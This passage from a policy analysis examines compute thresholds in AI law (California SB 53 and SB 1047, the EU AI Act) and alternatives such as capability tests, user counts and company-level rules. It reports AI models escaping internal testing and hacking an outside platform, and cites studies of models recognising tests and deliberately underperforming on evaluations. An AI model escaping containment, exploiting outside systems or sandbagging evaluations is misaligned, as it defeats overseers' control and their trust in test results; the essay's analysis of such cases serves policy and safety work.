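| SB 1047 | 10^26, plus the cost test | Probably, if the models met both tests |
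| EU AI Act, without the code of practice | 10^25 for the systemic-risk class | Doubtful, unless the hack caused serious harm to property |
| SB 53 with both proposed changes | 10^25 | Probably |

The hack fell outside the law mainly because lawmakers made reporting depend largely on death, injury or catastrophic damage. Lowering the compute threshold would probably have made no difference unless the definition of a reportable incident also changed. A change to the definition alone would have been enough if the models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold may also have excluded the hack, but only the models' training totals could confirm that.

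If the legislature fixes only the incident definition, the compute threshold will determine which future breakouts developers have to report, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it will exclude some of them. According to the governor's summary, models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms in dozens of recent incidents. A regulator would want to know about a successful hack regardless of whether the model was trained with 8 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 operations.

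A compute threshold is also less useful for incident reporting than for deciding which models to test. Before release, nobody knows what a model can do, so a first filter that is easy to apply makes sense. After a hack, everyone involved has much better evidence of what the model can do. A law could take account of that evidence by using compute only to select companies, then requiring those companies to report serious incidents involving any of their models. It would still miss companies that had never trained a model above the threshold.

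### The attorney general's lawsuit

The gap in SB 53 didn't prevent the state from acting against OpenAI. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company for more information about its models' security and risks. Bonta sued in November. The central allegation, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), is that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack.

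A court would have to decide whether that allegation is true and whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI's announcement establishes that its models carried out the hack, but it doesn't settle either question. The state's view that the incident wasn't reportable doesn't clear the company either, because a developer can have inadequate safeguards without causing the kind of harm that SB 53 requires it to report.

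The lawsuit may reveal facts that the reporting system missed, possibly including the models' training compute. But the lawsuit depends on Bonta already knowing about the hack. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the state might have heard about it from Hugging Face or a whistleblower, or not at all. Lawsuits are also slow, and a regulator trying to prevent a similar breakout at another company needs the information within days.

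### Capping a share of a company's compute

In early December 2026, Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would use compute differently. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the Keeping Human Control of AI Act would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies can spend on recursive self-improvement, the governor's office's term for a model designing its own successor without human input. The bill targets the five fastest-moving companies. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent organisations would verify the companies' monthly safety reports. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls the caps "speed limits".

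The November recommendations had already called for a power to cap self-improvement. Such a cap also fits McCandlish's prediction that progress could keep accelerating as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow. A compute threshold for individual models would not capture that acceleration, but a limit on the computing power used for the research might slow it.

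The quantity to measure would be roughly:

share = chip-hours spent on self-improvement ÷ the company's total chip-hours

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to measure something similar. Companies would log each computing job with its chip-hours, type of work, user, model and data. Auditors could then separate research that makes models more capable from other work, such as serving customers. In one example, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen think simple logging would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

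A share can hide a very large amount of work. Suppose a company runs 500,000 H100 chips continuously for a quarter, about 2,190 hours, with a 20 percent cap on self-improvement:

500,000 × 2,190 × 0.2 ≈ 219 million chip-hours

At the rate Clark assumed for training, that is about 6 × 10^26 operations, six times California's threshold for a single model. If the company doubled its chips, it could double its self-improvement research and stay within the cap. The state could respond by lowering the permitted share in its quarterly adjustments, but officials would also need to watch the total. Better algorithms could also let researchers achieve more with the same chip-hours.

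Someone would have to decide which work counts as self-improvement. A coding model might write software for customers and later help train its successor on the same chips, and a company might label the training work product development. The dispute would resemble the disagreements about synthetic data in training totals, but auditors would have to settle it for thousands of jobs instead of one model. Dean and Larsen devote a separate supplement to distinguishing capabilities research from other research.

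Because the cap would apply to a company's activity, it could slow research that never produces a very large model. The state might also learn about breakouts sooner from the monthly reports than it does under SB 53, depending on what companies have to include. But the cap itself wouldn't identify dangerous models. A company could comply with the cap while training a model with 10^27 operations, or exceed the cap without training any model above 10^26.

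## How a metric changes the institutions that use it

Once lawmakers write a number into a law, officials have to collect it, check it and decide when to change it, and companies have a reason to plan around it. This can affect what officials pay attention to and make the number less informative. Social scientists have studied such effects for decades in law schools, hospitals, banks and engineering agencies. Some of their findings clearly apply to compute thresholds, but others may not because AI developers have different incentives.

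### Putting unlike models on one scale

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". A price, for example, lets a buyer compare a house with a car by turning a difference in kind into a difference in amount. Officials who can't study every AI model in detail need some simplification like this, but they lose any information the metric leaves out.

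People sometimes object to the comparison itself. In *The Struggle for Water* (1998), Wendy Espeland describes how planners at the US Bureau of Reclamation weighed alternatives to a proposed Arizona dam that would have flooded much of the Yavapai reservation at Fort McDowell. The planners could add the community's losses to their calculations, but many Yavapai didn't accept that the value of their ancestral land could be traded off against water storage.

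Training compute puts very different models on one scale, as if they differed only in size. The genome model Evo 2 was trained with less than a two-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. Evo 2 generates genetic sequences and Grok 4 is a general-purpose chatbot, so a regulator can't tell from that ratio which one could do more to help someone make a pathogen. Even among language models, Hooker questions whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in risk.

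The texts of the laws give direct evidence of commensuration, the reduction of different qualities to a single measure. President Biden's order preserved one difference in kind by setting a separate threshold for biological models. California, New York and Illinois adopted the order's general threshold without the biological one, and they define "frontier model" by a single number. The use of a single metric may not explain the omission, however. The three laws cover only general-purpose foundation models, and legislators may have intended to leave specialized models to other rules.

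The same thing happens in political arguments. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he again criticized the threshold, pointing out that it is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models and saying it could bring in developers of less capable systems.

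Sacks may be right that compliance would cost small companies proportionally more, but a model trained with far less compute than frontier models isn't necessarily far behind them. Four days after Sacks made his argument, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations, under a tenth of Sacks's figure for the frontier.

### Why officials prefer rules that look impersonal

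In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders distrust their judgment. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies disputed the Corps's figures, so the Corps made its methods of calculation more uniform. French state engineers, whose elite training gave them higher standing, were freer to rely on their own judgment.

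Porter's comparisons of historical cases make the explanation plausible without ruling out others. If it also applies to AI, legislators under pressure will choose a fixed number over an official's assessment of danger, even if the assessment would be more accurate.

California's rules for revising SB 53 fit that prediction fairly well. According to the California Department of Technology, which has to carry out the yearly review, the statute tells it to take five things into account:

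- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell, before they train or release a model, that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to decide whether the law covers a person or model
- whether someone other than the developer can verify that decision

Training compute does well on advance notice and simplicity. It does worse on verification than it might seem, because leading developers keep their totals secret and California doesn't make them publish them. None of the five criteria concerns how accurately a definition identifies dangerous models. The department could still consider accuracy, because the statute also requires it to assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes and to keep the definitions in line with the scientific literature. But if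 a simple measure and a more accurate one conflict, the listed criteria mostly favor the simple one.

The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed the bill that Sacks criticized, the department would have a legal reason to recommend 10^25, even without new evidence that danger begins at that level.

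California legislators gave up broader definitions over the course of two bills. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model expected to have capabilities similar to what that much compute would have produced in 2024. The second part would have accounted for improvements in algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model trained with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 could have met the test. Legislators replaced this second part with a requirement that the training also cost more than $100 million. The newsletter writer thezvi said in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this change "severely weakens" the bill. Transformer, although it defends compute thresholds, thought a similar-capabilities clause was worth having. It called the clause "a bit of a fudge" but said that fudges are sometimes necessary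 in a fast-moving industry.

Legislators also narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes that September. The table shows the most relevant changes to both bills.

| Bill | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected capabilities | More than 10^26 operations, and a training cost above $100 million |
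| SB 53 | Included foundation models below the compute threshold | Excludes them |
| SB 53 | The attorney general could change by regulation which developers the law covered | The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |
| SB 53 | Defined "dangerous capabilities" separately | Folds them into the definition of "catastrophic risk" |
| SB 53 | Some kinds of incident counted even if they caused no harm | These kinds count only if they cause harm |
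| SB 53 | Revenue test for large developers set at $100 million | Set at $500 million |
| SB 53 | Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |

The change to the attorney general's power best fits Porter's account, because legislators removed an official's discretion to adjust the law's scope and kept a fixed number in the statute. They also dropped all requirements for smaller foundation models. SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold.

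Ordinary lobbying explains much of the rest. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the state chamber of commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. A higher revenue test and the removal of audits reduced the burden on companies without making the rules more impersonal. The committee's list doesn't link each change to an objection, so it doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from distrust of officials.

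Legislators may also have wanted rules that companies can apply before training starts, which is useful even when everyone trusts the regulator. The legislative record therefore moderately supports Porter's explanation. It clearly shows that fixed numbers survived while discretion and capability clauses did not, but the reasons are less certain.

### When the people being measured respond

Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools reacted to the yearly ranking in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Their 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity* uses the term reactivity for the way people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Their 2016 book *Engines of Anxiety* expands this research, drawing on more than 200 interviews with administrators, students and others.

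A school can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so administrators felt they had to keep up with their rivals. *Rating the Rankings*, a shorter account by the same researchers in *Contexts*, describes schools spending heavily on "improving their numbers regardless of the educational merit". For years the ranking counted admission-test scores only for full-time first-year students. Some schools therefore improved their rank by steering applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes or admitting them as transfers in the second year.

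Interviews are good evidence of how administrators understood their choices, but they can't show how much of the change the ranking caused. A compute threshold also works differently from a ranking, because a developer gains nothing under SB 53 by using fewer operations than a rival on the same side of the 10^26 threshold. If developers respond to the threshold, the effect should therefore appear mainly among models close to it.

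Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found this pattern in France in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), which used records covering the whole population of firms from 1995 to 2007. Several French labour laws applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. These firms had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with workers and follow stricter rules for mass layoffs. The number of firms dropped sharply at 50 employees, whereas without the laws it would be expected to decline smoothly as size increased. In 2000, about 400 manufacturing firms had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50.

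They used the size of this drop to estimate what the laws cost. In their model, the burden on firms was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour, and the whole economy lost 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. The drop is strong evidence that firms responded to the threshold, but the cost estimates depend much more on the model's assumptions.

Some of the firms may have reported 49 employees to the tax authorities while employing more. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier (2010) found a much weaker effect at the threshold when they used social-security declarations instead of tax records.

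AI developers have less reason to hold back than these firms did. A French manager who stopped at 49 workers gave up a small amount of output. A developer that shrinks its training run gives up capability, which is the main thing it is selling. How much it gives up depends on how far above the threshold it wanted to be. In Jared Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, loss, the score for how badly a model predicts text, changes with compute roughly as:

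loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

A developer that cut a planned training run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 to avoid California's threshold would raise its model's loss by about 1.4 percent. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the cut would set the developer back by a little over three months. But a developer that planned to use 3 × 10^26 operations would have to cut its run by 70 percent to reach the same size. That would raise the model's loss by about 6 percent and set the developer back by about 14 months.

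Few leading companies would accept a 14-month delay to avoid publishing safety documents and reporting incidents, especially when the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A smaller developer might accept a delay of three months. A company that has already trained a frontier model would gain less by keeping its next model below the threshold, because it would remain a frontier developer under SB 53. It would still avoid the transparency report and the incident reports for the new model.

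Changing how a training run's compute is counted would be much easier for a developer than changing the run itself. The developer could settle doubtful items in its compute total in its own favour without losing any capability. The French evidence suggests looking for this kind of avoidance first. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has done it as long as developers keep their totals and the calculations behind them secret.

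### Whether models cluster below the thresholds

If developers were avoiding California's threshold, an unusual number of models should fall just below 10^26 operations. The public data are too thin to test this. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's list had about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 and three above as of May 2026. If those fifteen were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the expected number in the top part of the range, from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26, would be:

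15 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 4.5

Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if about nine or more of the fifteen were there. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because outside estimates can be off by a factor of two. Garicano and colleagues, by contrast, had data on thousands of firms and could distinguish those with 49 employees from those with 50.

Public information about individual developers is mostly evidence against clustering just below the threshold. OpenAI and xAI have trained models well above 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that some of the company's 2026 models were well below that figure, whereas a company trying only to avoid the law would have stopped just short of it. Anthropic has also recommended a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models. Still, these are a few large companies, and smaller ones may behave differently.

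The European threshold is a better place to look. Its duties are heavier, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and many more companies can afford a 10^25 run. The sample should also grow, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Researchers would also need accurate compute totals for models just below the threshold, which the Commission is better placed than outsiders to collect.

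### When a measure becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He was writing about monetary policy, where the relation between the money supply and other economic quantities broke down after the authorities tried to use it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly in 1976 that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to track.

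Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined a severe case in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). From 2001 to 2005, the English health service publicly rated each of its organisations from zero to three stars, based largely on a few targets. Managers of failing organisations could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood compared the official figures with audits, inspections and patient surveys to check whether the reported improvements were believable. They couldn't isolate the effect of the targets because they had no control group.

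The improvements looked impressive. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 2000 some services managed only 40 percent, but by 2003, after the target began to affect the ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004.

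But inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit started only when they came in. According to the official figures, 96 percent of emergency patients in 2004–05 left within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in an independent survey said they had. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result.

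Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Some of it probably was, since faster ambulances and shorter waits are valuable in themselves. Training compute is different because using fewer operations doesn't make a model safer. If a developer brings its total under a threshold without reducing the model's abilities, it avoids the duties that apply above it, but the model is just as dangerous.

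Banks offer a closer parallel to AI developers, because both know far more than their regulators about the risks they create. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could estimate the risk of their own loans, and those estimates determined how much capital they had to hold against losses. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the change in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for a time some loans came under the banks' own models and others under the older, simpler rules. The researchers could therefore compare the two systems under similar economic conditions.

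For loans under the new system, the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. These loans had higher default rates and larger losses than loans under the old, simpler rules, yet the banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had told the regulator. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the law-school and health-service studies provide, because the loans under the old rules serve as a comparison.

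The German study supports the case for compute thresholds. The simpler rules were less precise, but banks had fewer opportunities to manipulate them. A regulator that replaced the compute threshold with developers' own estimates of risk could end up with a less reliable measure, even though such estimates are more relevant in principle.

Compute has become a worse guide to capability. Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target, probably doesn't explain the change. Chinchilla appeared in 2022, before any compute threshold was in force, and DeepSeek-V3 appeared eight months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Developers also have a commercial reason to save compute, even without regulation.

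Audits can catch a developer that hides part of its training compute, but they can't help when better algorithms have made even an accurate total a less useful proxy for risk. In that case, the regulator has to move the threshold or use another measure. Counting rules could still cause the problem that Goodhart and Campbell described. But the European Commission's exceptions for public synthetic data and teacher models reward methods that developers already have commercial reasons to use, so it will be hard to tell how much the rules increase their use.

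### What happens to a regulator's attention

Bevan and Hood argue that managing by targets means letting the measured part of performance stand for the whole. This works if the unmeasured part doesn't matter, or if it improves along with the measured part. It failed at one eye hospital because managers concentrated on new patients. A regulator could make a similar mistake by concentrating on the largest training runs and neglecting dangerous models below the compute threshold.

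California's review of its definitions shows how a statute can steer attention. The Department of Technology invited comments through a form with headings for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and a space for optional input. It said it would consider only comments submitted through the form before 1 June 2026. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face the following month, so none of those comments could discuss the incident, though the department may still consider it as recent evidence.

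This is direct evidence of what the law directed officials to ask about, but it doesn't show what they ignored. Governor Newsom ordered a separate review within about two months of the hack, and the summary of its recommendations doesn't mention training compute. A serious public incident was evidently enough to draw the state's attention to something other than compute. Officials might not have reacted so quickly to a danger that wasn't public.

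Researchers have also questioned how much attention compute gets. Bommasani writes that many measures could serve as thresholds but that policymakers have seriously considered "relatively few". In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, known for safety research at OpenAI, faulted safety advocates for relying on training FLOP. Yo Shavit, who had proposed in 2023 that governments could monitor chips to check compliance with rules on large training runs, defended the measure. Specialists were therefore openly questioning the measure before the Hugging Face hack, but their dispute isn't evidence of how regulators were spending their time.

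*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rough count of the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, grouped by whether they aim to stop prohibited work on monitored chips, track new chips or find hidden ones. It concludes that the proposals focus more on monitored chips than on the other two problems. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need less compute. Satellites can reliably find a site that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller sites.

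The imbalance may come partly from how they grouped the measures. The table adds up their results, counting each type of measure once for every proposal that includes it.

| Aim | Types of measure | Entries across the eight proposals | Average proposals per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop prohibited work on monitored chips | 15 | 56 | 3.7 |
| Track new chips | 11 | 34 | 3.1 |
| Find hidden chips | 8 | 30 | 3.8 |

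Measures for monitored chips have more entries than measures for finding hidden ones, but they are also divided into more types. A typical measure of either kind appears in about the same number of proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten also included only agreements that rely on controlling hardware, so their count can't show whether a focus on compute distracts people from other ways to reduce risk.

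Regulators' records would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare the staff hours and money that an agency spends on models above and below a threshold, or check whether its reports mention smaller models less often after the threshold takes effect. None of the evidence here measures staff time or spending, so the claim that compute thresholds draw regulators away from other dangers is still a hypothesis, supported by the wording of laws and by analogy with other fields.

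### Whether compute created the attention

The threshold may not have taken attention away from anything, because legislators might not have regulated advanced AI at all without a simple number. CSIS notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often been serious obstacles to legislation. Legislators didn't have to invent a definition because they could use a figure that had already appeared in a presidential order.

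SB 53 also requires companies that cross its thresholds to disclose information about capabilities and risk management that a count of operations can't provide. According to the California Assembly, earlier amendments would have required developers to set capability thresholds and disclose when their models exceeded them. The version that passed still requires large frontier developers to explain how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how they use outside evaluators, and how they manage risks from models they use internally.

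In 2025 California's legislature passed both SB 53 and SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that doesn't depend on training compute. This is some evidence that a focus on compute doesn't crowd out other AI regulation. Defenders also acknowledge the limits of thresholds. Transformer, for example, says they are poorly suited to problems such as non-consensual sexual imagery and racial bias, which need other approaches.

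Biological models are a weaker example of neglect than they might seem. Biden's separate rule for them was itself a compute threshold, so counting operations had first brought these models to the federal government's attention.

Legislators may not have had to make SB 53 so narrow to pass it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had approved the bill 10 to 0 before changes excluded smaller models and removed the attorney general's power. The broader version might still have failed later, especially since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before. A compute threshold may have made the law possible even if the legislature didn't need to exclude every model below it.

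## Other ways to decide which models and companies to regulate

A legislature that wants a simple trigger for its rules could set a compute threshold below 10^26 operations, or one that changes over time. It could also use a measure other than training compute, such as what a model can do, how many people use it, or how much its developer earns and spends.

### Lower and moving compute thresholds

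The smallest change would be to lower the American threshold to 10^25, the figure the EU already uses. Anthropic (2026) recommends this for large companies in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A lower threshold keeps the practical advantages that Heim and Koessler listed, such as early notice and easy counting. It would have raised the number of covered models on Epoch AI's May 2026 list from three to about eighteen, but DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Evo 2 would still have been below it.

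The number of models above any fixed threshold also keeps growing. The Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 commentary *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It objects that lawmakers meant the threshold to cover a handful of systems.

A law could raise or lower the threshold on a schedule, depending on whether the legislature wants to track larger training runs or better algorithms. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26. If it halves every eight months to keep up with algorithms, it falls to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years. If it instead rises fivefold a year with the largest runs, it reaches 2.5 × 10^27 over the same period, 200 times the lower figure.

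Regulators could also compare each model with the leading ones. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Hooker's yearly percentile is based on similar reasoning. A relative rule keeps the number of covered models small without requiring forecasts of algorithmic progress. However, a model doesn't become safer because a competitor releases a better one. If a rule covered only the five most capable models, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might become exempt within a year.

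A rule can also depend on a model's age. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The rule was designed to slow AI development, not to decide which companies to regulate. Auditors could check when training ended much more easily than they could check a capability, but the wait helps only if someone uses it to study the model.

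### What the European Commission can change

The AI Act already includes several alternatives to a fixed compute threshold. Its Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it decides whether to place a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy use
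- the types of input and output, for example text or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The Act doesn't weight these criteria or set a minimum number that a model must meet, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. Once six months have passed since a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider it. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so even these broad criteria don't cover a specialized model such as Evo 2.

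The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. As the Center for Data Innovation points out, SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

The Commission doesn't seem to have used either power. The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026, and no designation of a model below it has become public. Timing may be part of the reason, since the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. It may also lack the test results needed to justify a designation.

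### Capability tests and indexes

A capability threshold applies when a model passes a set score on a test of some dangerous skill, such as hacking. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he would prefer this to a compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with companies on testing models, to write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Capability tests measure danger much more directly than training compute does. They could cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses and exempt a large model that can't do anything dangerous.

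A regulator could also use an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index builds on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates a model's ability and each test's difficulty together:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. If a is 1 and C is two units above D, the expected score is 88 percent. The method can therefore compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. A law could cover every model above a fixed value of C or within a certain distance of the most capable model.

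Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government use this index to measure progress at the frontier, and add some private tests so that companies can't inflate their scores as easily. But a single index hides uneven abilities, much as a compute total does. The 8-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-6 Astra at speeding up graphics-chip code would probably have a low overall score, and a protein model can't take most of the tests.

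Capability tests also come late, because a developer can't test a model until it is at least partly trained, and by then someone could steal the parameters. The two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face escaped during internal testing, so a rule triggered by the test result would have come too late to require a more secure test environment. Testing partly trained versions would help, but later training can raise the scores sharply, as reinforcement learning did for DeepSeek-V3's base model.

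A model's evaluation score depends heavily on how hard the evaluators try, since a larger token budget or a little fine-tuning can raise it considerably. A good score shows that a model has a skill, but a model with a poor score may have it too if the evaluators didn't try hard enough. A law based on evaluations would therefore have to specify the token budget, the tools and the amount of fine-tuning as well as the score threshold.

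A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. If one transcript of each kind were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test transcript the higher rating about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. The models could often recognise tests, but the study doesn't show that they changed their behaviour as a result.

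Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found such a change in a 2024 experiment. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a goal that depended on mathematics and let it find a document saying that models scoring above 50 percent in arithmetic would lose that ability. The model's accuracy was 34 percent, compared with 99 percent when a high score had no such penalty. The setup was artificial, and both studies used models that are now old. Still, a regulator can't assume that a newer model will always do its best on a test that decides whether people restrict it.

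Evaluators can partly counter a model that hides its skills if they can retrain it. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a small number of good examples was often enough to bring the skill back. But evaluators need deep access to the model and some examples of the skill to do this. Compute totals don't have this weakness, because a model can't change how much compute its developer used to train it.

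The choice of evaluator matters too. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who warns that without licensing, auditors will compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping" in its framework and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. The German banks that underestimated the risk of their own loans are a good reason to take this problem seriously.

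Lifland and colleagues would ideally go further and have independent assessors estimate the total risk from each company, which could account for its safeguards as well as its models' capabilities. As an example, they give a limit of less than 1 percent existential risk a month. They acknowledge that such assessments are subjective and would need more preparation than their other proposals. Regulators have no test that can show whether a company's monthly risk is 0.5 or 2 percent.

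### Counting users

The number of users is a better guide than training compute to harms that grow with use. The EU's Digital Services Act already places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues give the number of users as an example of a possible threshold for AI. Such a threshold could cover a popular companion chatbot regardless of its training compute.

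User counts are much less useful for the harms that SB 53 addresses. One competent user may be enough for a biological attack, and a model's user count is zero before release, when testing would be most valuable. The developer of an open-weight model can count downloads but not the people who use the copies. A user threshold would also not have covered the models involved in the July hack if they were still available only inside OpenAI at the time.

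### Regulating the company instead of the model

Under entity-based regulation, a company's characteristics determine whether it has duties. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests basing this decision on a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute. The proposal would keep some rules for particular models and uses but put less emphasis on them. The essay also recommends that regulators pay more attention to a developer's procedures and activities.

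Entity-based regulation suits developers that get strong results from modest training runs. Even if research took only a tenth of Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026, the company would pass a yearly threshold of $1 billion in a little over three months, however much compute it used for any one model. An entity-based law could also cover a company's unreleased models, its smaller models and the software around them without a separate threshold for each.

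How much an organisation spends gives little information about what it builds. A $1 billion spending threshold would miss a university group with a hazardous biological model, but it could cover a large company that spent that much on products that pose no catastrophic risk. Revenue is a worse measure than spending, because a well-funded laboratory can train powerful models for years before it sells anything.

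Combining measures can help, but much depends on whether a model must meet all of them or just one to be regulated. The final version of SB 1047 set both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, and a model was exempt if it fell below either one. In the EU, a model can be classed as a systemic risk either because of its compute or by designation. The EU's approach leaves fewer gaps but gives companies less certainty about whether the law covers them.

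### The dispute over Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic has changed its position on thresholds. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier proposal based on company size, with thresholds of about $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. Anthropic then supported SB 53, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The June 2026 framework combines the two approaches. It covers only developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

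The framework says these thresholds reflect Anthropic's "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", but it gives no evidence that danger begins near 10^25. It also says that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. In its earlier endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic defended exemptions for small companies, arguing that they are less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens.

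A covered developer would have to publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to customers, which could include models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The framework would improve incident reporting less, because it keeps California's requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury before it must be reported.

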